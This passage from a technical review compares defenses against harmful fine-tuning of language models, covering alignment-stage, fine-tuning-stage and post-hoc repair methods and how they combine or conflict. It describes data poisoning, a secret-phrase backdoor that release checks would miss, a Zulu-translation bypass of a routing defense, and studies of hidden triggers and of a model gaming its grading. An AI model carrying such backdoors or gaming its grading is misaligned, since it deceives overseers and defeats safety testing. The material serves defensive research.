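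A likely explanation is that Booster simulates only one small attack step, so its protection holds only near the weights where safety training ended. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the model out of that region, while Lisa's pull keeps it nearby. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by tracking the size of the harmful gradient during a Lisa run. The four scores also can't show which defense is helping the other, because the baseline is symmetric in the two.

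The scores are averages over three seeds, but the paper gives no standard deviations. The comparison also assumes that the combined runs used the same settings as the separate ones. Even so, the gap on Gemma with SST-2 is 20 points, which only a large error could explain.

Antibody, whose stages were designed to work together, did only somewhat better than this improvised pair on Llama and Qwen, and did worse on Gemma. Its average harmful score over the three tasks was 1.3% against the pair's 1.8% on Llama, and 0.7% against 1.7% on Qwen. On Gemma it averaged 4.7% against 2.7%, because its harmful score on SST-2 was 11.3%.

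#### Lisa on a model hardened with Vaccine

Huang and colleagues had already combined Lisa with Vaccine, using Llama2-7B and files of 5,000 examples based on SST-2.

| Poison ratio | No defense | Vaccine | Lisa | Both | Multiplicative baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6% | 26.6% | 34.9% | 27.9% | 26.8% |
| 0.05 | 49.1% | 48.5% | 36.6% | 30.3% | 36.2% |
| 0.1 | 51.6% | 52.7% | 40.2% | 32.3% | 41.1% |
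| 0.2 | 52.5% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 36.2% | 43.4% |
| 0.3 | 53.6% | 53.0% | 43.6% | 37.6% | 43.1% |

Vaccine alone made almost no difference once the file contained harmful data. But adding it to Lisa lowered the harmful score by six to eight points, so a developer who had tested Vaccine only on its own would have wrongly discarded it.

The results on clean data suggest why. With no harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, the model trained with Vaccine scored eight points lower on harm than the model trained without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data erased this advantage, while Lisa preserved it. Raising the poison ratio from 0 to 0.1 added 5.3 points of harm with Lisa alone and 4.4 points with both defenses. Vaccine therefore hardly changed how well Lisa resisted the attack, but it gave Lisa a safer model to start from.

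This explanation doesn't work for Booster and Lisa, at least on GSM8K. There, the ordinary Llama model scored only 2.1% after fine-tuning on clean data, which left little room for a safer starting point. Booster seems to have slowed the damage instead.

The Vaccine results have no error bars, and the same paper lists two scores, 51.6% and 46.2%, for what appears to be the same undefended run at a poison ratio of 0.1. The pair beats the baseline by 5.5 to 8.8 points at all four nonzero poison ratios, but the rows probably use the same aligned models, as in the test of Vaccine with Booster.

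#### Lisa after a data filter

Lisa can also protect against harmful data that another defense misses. Huang and colleagues screened the user's data with a moderation model and then ran Lisa on what remained. At a poison ratio of 0.5, the harmful score was 46.2% without a defense, 41.2% with the filter, 41.3% with Lisa and 33.7% with both. The combined score is slightly better than the 36.8% expected if each defense had reduced the score by the same proportion as it did alone.

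At a poison ratio of 0.1, the pair had a harmful score of 34.2%, above the baseline of 28.3%. This is weak evidence that the protections fail to multiply, because the pair was unlikely to reach the baseline. The same model scored about 34% when it was trained only on safety data, and neither the filter nor Lisa is designed to make a model much safer than it was to begin with. Researchers who use the baseline should check that it isn't lower than the model's harmful score before the attack.

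### Constrained fine-tuning on Antibody's alignment stage

Entesari and Fazlyab treat the safety of the starting model as a limit that fine-tuning must respect. For each safety example, they measure Δ, the rise in loss on the safe answer since fine-tuning began. Their aim is that no more than 5% of the examples have a Δ above 0.1, which corresponds to a drop of about 10% in the probability of the safe answer. Since a count of violations has no useful gradient, they replace it with a smoother condition:

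*g*(*w*) = average of max(0, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1)) − 0.05 ≤ 0

With these values, the expression inside the average simplifies to max(0, 10Δ). The condition therefore keeps the average rise below 0.005, counting any improvement as zero, and is stricter than the original aim.

At each step, the method checks whether the update for the user's task would push *g* up too fast. If not, it leaves the update alone. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction that satisfies the limit:

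update direction = −∇*L* − λ∇*g*, with λ = max(0, (κ*g* − ∇*g*·∇*L*) / ‖∇*g*‖²)

Here κ sets how quickly *g* may approach the limit. The extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

Because the limit is relative to the starting model, a safer starting model should lead to a safer result. Entesari and Fazlyab tested this in an appendix by applying their method to models from Antibody's alignment stage. The setup was the same as in their tests of Vaccine and Booster, with a poison ratio of 0.5. Before the attack, the Antibody-aligned models had harmful scores of 20.4% (Qwen-3.5-4B), 22.4% (Qwen-3.5-9B) and 42.6% (Llama-3.1-8B), compared with 35.0%, 54.6% and 78.6% after ordinary safety training. The table shows the scores after the attack.

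| Model and task | No defense | Constrained fine-tuning only | Antibody, both stages | Antibody alignment, constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, SST-2 | 54.6% | 34.0% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, AG News | 54.5% | 34.0% | 24.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | 63.7% | 36.0% | 51.9% | 34.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, SST-2 | 67.0% | 53.9% | 33.0% | 44.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, AG News | 67.2% | 53.6% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
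| Qwen-3.5-9B, GSM8K | 68.1% | 54.8% | 49.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 91.0% | 77.6% | 47.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 91.5% | 78.5% | 50.8% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 89.4% | 79.4% | 72.1% | 54.3% |

On the two larger models, starting from Antibody's alignment stage lowered the harmful score of constrained fine-tuning by 9 to 25 points. On Qwen-3.5-4B it made little difference, and the small increases in harmful score on SST-2 and AG News were about as large as the variation between seeds.

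As the second stage, Antibody's own weighting was safer than constrained fine-tuning on SST-2 and AG News for every model, while constrained fine-tuning was safer on GSM8K but less accurate. After Antibody's alignment stage, the three models solved 19.8%, 34.7% and 30.0% of the GSM8K problems with constrained fine-tuning, compared with 38.3%, 51.0% and 33.3% with Antibody's weighting.

Constrained fine-tuning preserved the ordinary starting models almost perfectly but lost much of the safety Antibody had added. On Qwen-3.5-4B with SST-2, the score rose from 20.4% to 37.8%. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the loss on safe answers doesn't capture everything Antibody's alignment stage adds. They also chose the limits for ordinary starting models and did not adjust those limits.

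#### What the experiment leaves open

The unequal training that complicated the Vaccine and Booster results affects this comparison too. Antibody's alignment stage uses a different objective from the ordinary stage and makes 20 passes through the alignment data instead of three. Entesari and Fazlyab point out that the safer starting models can't be credited to either change alone. They also gave the refusal loss a weight of 1, twenty times the value in the original paper, so their results may understate how well Antibody can work.

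The experiment also lacks a score for ordinary fine-tuning on the models from Antibody's alignment stage, which is needed to calculate the multiplicative baseline. On GSM8K, the composition beats the baseline if that score is above 42% for Qwen-3.5-9B and 61% for Llama-3.1-8B. Antibody with its weighting scored 49% and 72% on these models, and ordinary fine-tuning would presumably do no better. A gain beyond the baseline is therefore likely on Llama but less certain on Qwen-3.5-9B, where Antibody's score had a standard deviation of 13 points across seeds.

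## Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Alignment-stage and fine-tuning-stage defenses both tend to weaken at high learning rates or over many training steps. A repair starts from the finished model, so how that model became harmful should matter less. Nguyen and colleagues, whose own defense acts earlier, argue that a repair gives the provider more control over the models it releases, because other defenses may work only with certain training settings.

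Researchers have tried different repairs. Antidote sets some weights to zero, Panacea adds a calculated change to the weights, and Safe LoRA replaces parts of the fine-tuning update.

### Antidote

*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) assumes that certain weights are responsible for harmful answers, and that removing them restores safe behavior regardless of how they arose. The method needs a set of harmful questions with harmful answers.

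1. Run the fine-tuned model on the harmful examples and give each weight *w*ⱼ the score |*w*ⱼ| × ‖*X*ⱼ‖, averaged over the examples, where *X*ⱼ is the input that the weight multiplies.
2. Mark the fraction α of weights with the highest scores.
3. Set the marked weights to zero.

Antidote uses a score from model compression, where engineers delete the lowest-scoring weights, but it deletes the highest-scoring ones. The score is a weight's size multiplied by the length of its inputs. A weight of 0.5 whose inputs have length 4 scores 2, while a weight of 2 whose inputs have length 0.1 scores 0.2, so Antidote deletes the smaller weight first. The whole step took 0.04 hours, compared with 0.78 for fine-tuning.

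Many of the weights that score high on harmful text matter for any text, so a high score doesn't mean that a weight is specifically harmful. When Huang and colleagues calculated the weights' scores from harmless data instead, the model's average harmful score was 68.5%, only slightly worse than the 67.4% with harmful data. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from deleting important weights in general. This would also explain why deleting more weights hurts the customer's task. On SST-2, increasing the share of deleted weights from 5% to 25% lowered the harmful score from 68.7% to 57.0%, but it also lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 80.1%.

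#### Learning rate and training length

Huang and colleagues tested whether a repair is less sensitive to training settings by fine-tuning Llama2-7B on GSM8K at five learning rates, with a poison ratio of 0.2. The table shows the harmful scores.

| Learning rate | No defense | Vaccine | Lisa | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 52.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% | 53.5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 70.3% | 66.0% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
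| 10⁻⁵ | 80.1% | 79.4% | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 77.8% | 80.6% | 73.2% | 65.3% |
| 10⁻³ | 79.8% | 77.5% | 77.3% | 68.8% |

Vaccine no longer helps once the learning rate reaches 10⁻⁵. Lisa barely helps at 10⁻³, while Antidote still lowers the harmful score by 11 points at that rate. Training length gave a similar result. As the number of passes through the data rose from 1 to 40, the harmful score rose from 55.4% to 75.0% with Lisa, but only from 61.5% to 63.6% with Antidote.

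These results support the argument for repairs, with some qualifications. Antidote's procedure doesn't use the learning rate, but its harmful score still rises from 53.5% to 68.8% as the learning rate increases, because there is more damage to undo. At low learning rates, Lisa is the safer choice. Averaged over the five learning rates, Antidote also lowers accuracy from 17.3% to 13.9%, a much larger loss than the 0.38 points given in the paper's text.

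A provider could try to avoid the problem by capping the learning rate. Huang and colleagues argue that customers need high rates to learn their task, but without a defense, accuracy stopped improving once the rate reached 10⁻⁵. Their argument is stronger for Lisa, which slows learning. With Lisa, accuracy rose from 13.6% at 10⁻⁵ to 21.9% at 10⁻⁴, so the customer needs a rate at which Lisa protects less.

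### Panacea

Wang and colleagues started with an even simpler repair, adding random noise to the weights of the fine-tuned model. This made the model safer but also worse at its task. With the strongest noise, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0.7%. Panacea instead looks for a change of limited size ρ that raises the harmful loss *h* as fast as possible:

ε = ρ ∇*h*(*w*) / ‖∇*h*(*w*)‖

This is Booster's simulated attack step in the opposite direction. Panacea recalculates ε at every step of the customer's fine-tuning and updates the weights by

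*w* ← *w* − η [ ∇*L*(*w*) − λ(∇*h*(*w* + ε) − ∇*h*(*w*)) ]

where *L* is the loss on the customer's data. The λ term trains the model so that adding ε will raise the harmful loss more. When training ends, Panacea adds the last ε to the weights.

Wang and colleagues call this a post-fine-tuning defense, but the provider must run the modified training, which took 0.42 hours instead of 0.17. Nearly all of the protection comes from the final perturbation. On Llama2-7B with GSM8K and a poison ratio of 0.1, the harmful score was 45.8% without a defense, 44.3% with Panacea's training but no final perturbation, and 20.1% with both. Accuracy was about 16% each time. Reducing λ to a tenth of its default raised the harmful score only to 22.5%. A provider could perhaps get most of the benefit by calculating ε once, from a finished model.

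Wang and colleagues argue for repairs because they found that models with alignment-stage defenses still learn harmful behavior during fine-tuning. This held for Vaccine and for RepNoise, which trains the model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into noise. With Panacea, the harmful score also rose during training, but it stayed stable over the last few hundred steps, while the undefended model's score rose sharply.

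Panacea is still sensitive to how much of the data is harmful. Its harmful score rose from 9.9% at a poison ratio of 0.05 to 34.8% at 0.2 and 65.5% at 0.5. A larger perturbation lowered both the harmful score and accuracy. At a poison ratio of 0.1, doubling the final ε lowered the harmful score from 20.1% to 8.3% and accuracy from 16.7% to 15.1%. Multiplying it by five lowered them to 2.1% and 6.3%. To choose the right size, the provider would have to know roughly how strong the attack was.

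### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA needs no harmful examples and no extra training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, compare two versions of a model, usually the published base model and the chat model made from it. For each layer, they calculate the difference

*V* = *W*_aligned − *W*_unaligned

and treat it as a record of what safety training changed. The standard way to project an update Δ*W* onto the directions in *V* is to multiply it by *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ. Because the inverse is slow to calculate, Hsu and colleagues normally use *C* = *VV*ᵀ / ‖*V*‖ instead, where ‖*V*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The repair then has three steps:

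1. Calculate *C*Δ*W* for each layer.
2. Measure the cosine similarity between Δ*W* and *C*Δ*W*.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace Δ*W* with *C*Δ*W*. Otherwise, leave the layer alone.

The faster formula also rescales the update, so it isn't a true projection. Suppose *V* is a 2 by 2 matrix with 0.3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *C* then keeps 28% of an update in the first direction and 3% in the second. For an update with equal parts in both directions, the similarity is 0.78, so the method would replace it at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.5. With a *V* this small, replacing the update shrinks it in every direction, which moves the layer back toward its safety-trained weights.

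Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse from 3.0% to 95.8%. Applying Safe LoRA to every layer brought the share back to 3.0% and returned the model's score on a general conversation test almost exactly to its original value. In a more realistic test, they mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries and used Safe LoRA to replace the update in only seven layers. This lowered the share from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the quality score for summaries fell only slightly, from 50.7% to 49.8%. That score had been 34% before fine-tuning, so the repaired model kept nearly all of its improvement on the task.

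The right number of layers depends on the attack. Hsu and colleagues replaced 7, 18 and 34 layers when the share of harmful data was 10%, 30% and 50%, but a provider doesn't know this share in advance, so it has to rely on the threshold. Wang and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on three chat models, and it barely changed the harmful score on any of them. On Llama2-7B-Chat, the score fell from 47.2% to 46.8%. Accuracy also stayed within a point, which suggests that Safe LoRA left most of the updates in place. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned the threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that, on Qwen-2, changing the reference model mostly shifted the scale of the threshold.

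### How safe a repaired model can be

Entesari and Fazlyab tested Safe LoRA under a stronger attack, with a poison ratio of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5 for every model. The table shows the models' harmful scores on SST-2.

| Model | Before the attack | No defense | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 79.4% |

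Safe LoRA removed at least 93% of the harm that the attack had added to each model, and the strength of the attack hardly mattered. On Qwen-3.5-4B, the harmful score with Safe LoRA stayed between 35.1% and 36.4% as the poison ratio rose from 0.05 to 0.5, while the undefended model's score rose by 12 points. This is better evidence that repairs are insensitive to attack strength than the Antidote and Panacea papers offer for their own methods. However, the attacker wasn't adapting to the repair, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows how Safe LoRA works may be able to get around it.

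Safe LoRA depends on the alignment stage, though it may be largely independent of the attack. The repaired Llama model still gave harmful answers to 79.4% of the test prompts because the safety-trained model had done so for 78.6%. Poor safety training both weakens the model before the attack and limits what the repair can restore.

The multiplicative baseline describes this kind of repair badly. Safe LoRA left 66% of the undefended model's harmful score on Qwen-3.5-4B and 87% on Llama-3.1-8B, although it undid the attack about equally well on both. It is more useful to write

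repaired score = A + (1 − *r*)(U − A)

where A is the harmful score before the attack, U is the score after it, and *r* is the share of the damage that the repair undoes. For both of these models, *r* is about 0.93.

This formula implies that when the repair is strong, an alignment-stage defense helps far more by lowering the starting score A than by making the model resist the attack. Antibody's alignment stage lowered A to 20.4% on Qwen-3.5-4B. If an attack then raised the score to U = 50% and Safe LoRA worked as well as before, the repaired model would score about 22.5%. If the alignment stage also made the model more resistant, so that U was only 35%, the repaired score would be 21.4%. Entesari and Fazlyab did not test this combination, so *r* might be different for a model trained with Antibody.

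A repair that adds new safety training can lower the harmful score below its starting level. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small LoRA adapter on 100 safety examples after the attack. It uses only two layers, the ones that most increase and most reduce refusals when their weights are scaled up. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmful score was at most 0.2% at poison ratios up to 0.2, compared with 1.6% for an undefended model fine-tuned on only harmless data.

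### The cost in accuracy

Undoing the harmful part of an update can also undo the useful part. The next table shows GSM8K accuracy in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiment.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No defense | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 17.0% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 25.0% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 35.5% | 17.3% |

Safe LoRA removed almost everything the models had learned about math. Testing only on SST-2 could have hidden this. Qwen-3.5-4B already classified 94.0% of the reviews correctly before fine-tuning, so returning to that point would lose little accuracy. The repaired model scored 95.2%, compared with 97.3% without a defense. On GSM8K, constrained fine-tuning kept this model's harmful score about as low as Safe LoRA did and reached 26.7% accuracy, still far below the undefended model.

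The threshold may be part of the cause. Hsu and colleagues used 0.35 for the dialogue summaries, and a lower threshold leaves more of the update in place, including more of the harmful part. A more basic problem is that the difference between a base model and a chat model contains everything the chat training taught, not only safety. *CSULoRA* (2026), a later method that shrinks different parts of an update by different amounts, describes its estimate of the safety directions as a proxy that may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with unrelated learning.

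Antidote and Panacea have smaller drawbacks, but which of the two is safer varies between experiments. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison on Llama2-7B, Panacea was safer, with an average harmful score of 19.1% against Antidote's 22.3%. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SST-2. Compared with no defense, Panacea lowered the average harmful score from 11.5% to 5.2% and accuracy from 92.4% to 89.3%, while Antidote lowered the harmful score to 1.5% and accuracy to 84.9%.

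SLDR avoids most of the accuracy loss by using its adapter only for queries that look harmful. To identify them, it compares the model's internal representation of each query with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. On AG News, this gave 84.3% accuracy, compared with 72.7% when the adapter was always on. But any harmful query that looks harmless goes to the unrepaired model. SLDR gave little protection against an attack that translates requests into Zulu, with a harmful score of 61.5% compared with 66.8% without a defense. The scores don't show whether the adapter stayed off or was on but failed to produce refusals.

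### Repairs on top of earlier defenses

Huang and colleagues also combined Antidote with Vaccine and Lisa, using Llama2-7B and SST-2. The table shows the resulting harmful scores beside those they reported for each defense alone.

| Poison ratio | No defense | Vaccine | Lisa | Antidote | Vaccine and Antidote | Lisa and Antidote | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79.0% | 80.0% | 64.8% | 61.2% | 58.9% | 61.1% | 63.7% |
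| 0.2 | 79.4% | 81.5% | 68.2% | 64.6% | 62.3% | 61.6% | 63.7% |
| 0.5 | 80.2% | 81.9% | 72.1% | 64.5% | 61.7% | 60.9% | 60.6% |

Vaccine did not help on its own, but adding it to Antidote lowered the harmful score by two to three points. The pair scored three to four points below the multiplicative baseline. A lower starting score may explain this, as it may for Vaccine with Lisa. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model trained with Vaccine scored 44.8%, versus 52.3% with ordinary safety training. The attack erased this advantage, and Antidote may have recovered some of it.

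Lisa and Antidote together missed the baseline by 3 to 11 points. At a poison ratio of 0.1, the baseline was 50.2%, lower than the ordinary model's score after harmless fine-tuning, so the pair could hardly have reached it. The two defenses also overlap, because Lisa keeps the model close to its safety-trained weights and so leaves less damage for Antidote to undo.

Adding Lisa to Vaccine and Antidote raised the average harmful score from 61.0% to 62.7%, and Huang and colleagues recommend leaving Lisa out. The evidence for this is weak because the results have no error bars, and with 1,000 test prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points per score. The experiment can't reliably rank the three combinations, but it shows that none of them improved on Antidote by more than four points.

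Wang and colleagues ran Panacea only on models with ordinary safety training and on published chat models, so its effect when combined with Vaccine or Booster is unknown. Booster might weaken Panacea, because for a small perturbation Panacea raises the harmful loss by about ρ times the length of the harmful gradient, and Booster trains the model to make that gradient short.

### Release checks and output filters

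A provider can also test the fine-tuned model and decide whether to release it, without changing its weights. The deployment tests at OpenAI and Microsoft, described earlier, work this way. Testing doesn't reduce a model's accuracy, but a customer whose model fails gets nothing. The provider could instead repair only the models that fail and then test them again. This could leave fewer customers without a model, and customers with harmless data would usually avoid accuracy losses like those on GSM8K.

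A check can only find problems that its test prompts bring out. A model that gives harmful answers only when a prompt contains a secret phrase would pass if no test prompt contained it. Safe LoRA doesn't use prompts, so it may well miss different problems than the check does. Antidote and Panacea both rely on a collection of harmful examples. If that collection and the test prompts leave out the same kind of harm, the repair may fail to remove it and the check may fail to detect it. Most experiments on these two repairs couldn't reveal this problem, because the attack, the repair and the test prompts all used one dataset, BeaverTails. In one test, Wang and colleagues used other datasets for the attack and the test prompts, and Panacea still reduced the harmful score from 84.8% to 41.7% at a poison ratio of 0.1.

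An output filter is a separate model that reads each answer before the user sees it, so it depends less than a repair does on the original model's safety training. If a filter caught 90% of harmful answers from the repaired Llama-3.1-8B, users would receive harmful answers to about 8% of the test prompts instead of 79%. A second filter would add less if it missed the same answers, as already discussed for chatbot safeguards. Any filter that inspects examples one at a time also has proven limits on what it can catch.

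## Defenses that interfere with each other

Two defenses that both change a model's weights can conflict in several ways. The simplest is overwriting, in which a later defense replaces what an earlier one changed. For example, Antidote sets some weights to zero, and an alignment-stage defense may have relied on some of them.

Two defenses can also pull the same weights in different directions. Suppose defense 1 trains the model to lower a loss *f*₁, and defense 2 then trains it to lower *f*₂. A small step of size η by defense 2 changes *f*₁ by about

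−η ∇*f*₁·∇*f*₂

If the gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the step lowers both losses. If they point partly in opposite directions, the dot product is negative and the step raises *f*₁. For example, gradients of (3, 1) and (−1, 2) have a dot product of −1, so a step with η = 0.1 raises *f*₁ by about 0.1. Defense 2 would look successful on its own measure while weakening the protection from defense 1.

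### Predicting conflicts with Def\Con

Testing every pair of defenses takes a lot of computing. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes Def\Con, a less compute-intensive procedure that predicts conflicts from a description of the defenses. Def\Con refines an older rule that two defenses are compatible if they act at different stages (before, during or after training).

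The older rule fails for some watermarks. An owner can mark an image classifier by training it to give a chosen label to any image with a small patch in it. This creates a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger switches on, which the owner can later use to prove that a copy was stolen. But adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to withstand small changes to images, also weakens backdoors, so it can erase the watermark even though the two defenses act at different stages.

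Def\Con has four steps for a defense D₁ followed by a defense D₂:

1. Check whether both act at the same stage. If they do, go to step 2, and otherwise to step 3.
2. Check what D₂ changes. If it changes the whole model or all the training data, predict a conflict, because it will overwrite D₁. If it changes only some records or outputs, or nothing, predict no conflict.
3. Check whether D₁ makes use of a risk, as the watermark uses a backdoor. If it doesn't, predict no conflict.
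4. Check whether D₂ protects against that risk. If it does, predict a conflict, and otherwise none.

Duddu and colleagues compared the predictions with eight results from earlier research and with their own measurements of 30 other pairs. They used pictures of clothing and faces, and counted a pair as a conflict if either defense did worse in combination than alone on either dataset. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares in the second and third columns.

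| Test | Conflicts predicted | Compatible pairs predicted | Balanced accuracy, Def\Con | Balanced accuracy, older rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier research | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 90% | 40% |
| New measurements | 5 of 8 | 22 of 22 | 81% | 36% |

Adjusting the defenses' settings removed one of the three conflicts that Def\Con had missed, which raised Def\Con's balanced accuracy on the new pairs to 86%.

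The procedure is less general than these figures suggest. Duddu and colleagues had refined Def\Con using earlier research, so the first row isn't an independent test. In the second row, all five conflicts it predicted correctly involved a backdoor watermark followed by a defense that removes backdoors. Step 2 didn't predict overwriting for any tested pair, because the study left out the ten pairs in which both defenses act during training.

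One of the conflicts that Def\Con missed is especially relevant to weight repairs. Duddu and colleagues pruned adversarially trained classifiers to remove backdoors, and Def\Con predicted no conflict because adversarial training doesn't use a risk. But accuracy on attacked images fell from 77% to 46% for clothing and from 37% to zero for faces. They suspect the pruning removed parameters that the adversarial training depended on. If so, this was overwriting, which Def\Con checks for only when both defenses act at the same stage. Pruning doesn't always do this kind of damage, since Antidote also prunes a finished model and still lowered the harmful score of models trained with Vaccine.

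#### An illustration with two fine-tuning defenses

Duddu and colleagues built Def\Con to combine protections against different risks, such as privacy leaks, model theft and bias. They tested it only on image classifiers, apart from two pairs of protections tested on census data. The following hypothetical example applies its steps to harmful fine-tuning.

Let D₁ be the fine-tuning-stage defense in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024). The provider mixes safety examples that begin with a secret prompt into the customer's data, so the model learns to link this prompt with safe answers. After deployment, the provider adds the secret prompt to the start of every customer's system prompt. Let D₂ be a post-hoc repair that prunes the model to remove any backdoor the customer may have planted.

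The defenses act at different stages, so step 1 leads to step 3. D₁ uses a backdoor, which leads to step 4. Def\Con predicts a conflict because D₂ removes backdoors and may remove the provider's own trigger along with the customer's.

The procedure is less informative about most other pairs. Def\Con would predict no conflict between Booster and Lisa, because they act at different stages and neither relies on a backdoor. It would also predict no conflict between Lisa and Antidote. Yet Booster with Lisa beat the multiplicative baseline on two of three models, while Lisa with Antidote fell short of it.

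### When the order matters

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of changes to trained models. They combined knowledge editing, which changes particular facts; unlearning, which removes hazardous knowledge; and compression, which reduces the resources a model needs to run. For each pair, they applied the methods in both orders and measured how much the results differed. The table shows the difference in edit success, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Llama-3 8B.

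| Editing method | With Gradient Difference (unlearning) | With RMU (unlearning) | With GPTQ (compression) | With AWQ (compression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| MEMIT | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Combining edits made by fine-tuning with Gradient Difference unlearning gave an edit success of 0.99 in the better order and 0.32 in the other. With RMU, the order hardly mattered. Gradient Difference makes the unwanted text less likely while preserving the model's predictions on other data, whereas RMU disturbs the model's internal representations of the unwanted text. Knowing that a method is a form of unlearning is therefore little help in predicting how well it will combine with an edit.

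Compression interfered most consistently, damaging edits and often making unlearning harder. Pruning usually did less harm when applied before editing, but unlearning usually worked better when applied before compression. Most trends held on two other models, although the results for combining editing with compression varied.

A general test of ability would not have revealed much of this. When MEMIT was combined with Wanda, a pruning method, edit success differed by 0.24 depending on which was applied first, while scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, were nearly identical. Kolbeinsson and colleagues did not test defenses against harmful fine-tuning, but providers often compress models before deploying them, so a harmful score measured before compression may not describe the model they deploy.

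#### Defenses applied to the same language model

In a closer test, *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied pairs of safety, privacy and fairness defenses to six language models, one defense after the other. In 57 of 144 ordered combinations, the later defense reduced its own target risk but weakened the earlier protection. The paper measured the damage as the share of the earlier defense's gain that the later one reversed. If the earlier defense lowers a risk from 60% to 40% and the later one raises it to 45%, the share is 5/20, or 25%.

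Each combination was trained only once, and in 19 of the 57 conflicts less than 5% of the gain was reversed, so some of those 19 may be noise. Other conflicts were large and consistent. Continuous adversarial training, a safety defense that, like Vaccine, trains against perturbed embeddings, weakened both fairness defenses on all six models, reversing between 19% and 72% of their gains.

The order mattered here too. On a small Llama model, using RMU to remove private information reversed 31% of the gain from earlier safety training. When the safety training came second, it slightly improved the privacy protection. Results also varied between models, as another unlearning method reversed 70% of the safety gain on a small Gemma model but made a larger Gemma model safer.

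To look for a cause, Meng and colleagues examined 11 combinations and measured how each defense shifted the model's activations along a direction linked to the first risk. In all eight cases where the earlier protection weakened, the later defense shifted the activations back overall. In the three cases without damage, it shifted them further the same way. But the size of the reversal predicted the damage poorly. One of the smallest reversals occurred with the 70% loss on Gemma, and one of the largest with a loss of only 4.5%.

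Meng and colleagues then added a penalty for such reversals while training the later defense. In six of the conflicts, the penalty eliminated the damage and kept at least about 97% of the later defense's gain. They did not fine-tune the resulting models on harmful data, so it is unknown whether the preserved protection would survive an attack.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Some fine-tuning-stage defenses, such as SafeInstr and Lisa, use safety data alongside the customer's data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of harmful ones instead of diluting it. Poisoned data that did little on its own created a hidden backdoor once they added clean, contrasting data.

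In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the grading of simple tasks under a system prompt that encouraged this. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples alone raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 4.3% to 6.7% under the same prompt. When most of the training examples were clean answers under a normal prompt, the share under the encouraging prompt rose to 15.7%. Under the normal prompt, it stayed near its original level, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the change.

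Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples make the trigger a better predictor of the unwanted behavior than the task is. In the poisoned data, the trigger always appears with the same type of task, so the model can associate the behavior with the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trigger or the behavior. The explanation fits their finding that the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. General instruction data had a weaker effect in the grading experiment and none in two others.

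The result doesn't show that mixing in safety data makes ordinary harmful fine-tuning worse. Openly harmful examples remove refusals even without clean data, and Clarke and colleagues did not test SafeInstr or Lisa. These defenses mostly add refusals of harmful requests, which provide little contrast if the poisoned examples are about something else. The risk could be greater if the poisoned examples were harmful requests that shared a trigger, because refusals of similar requests without the trigger would then provide the contrast. The secret-prompt defense uses such a contrast deliberately. Its designers expected harmful examples without the secret prompt to strengthen the link between the prompt and safe answers.

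Clean data can also make harm harder to detect while reducing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, at most 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better, but the rate with the template was still 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it.

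A provider that mixes in safety data should therefore test the model trained on the complete mixture, because testing the customer's file alone could miss an interaction between the file and the safety data. The tests should also include prompts that resemble the customer's data in format and subject. A hosted provider can write such prompts because it has the file, but it may not recognize which feature acts as the trigger.

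### How the costs combine

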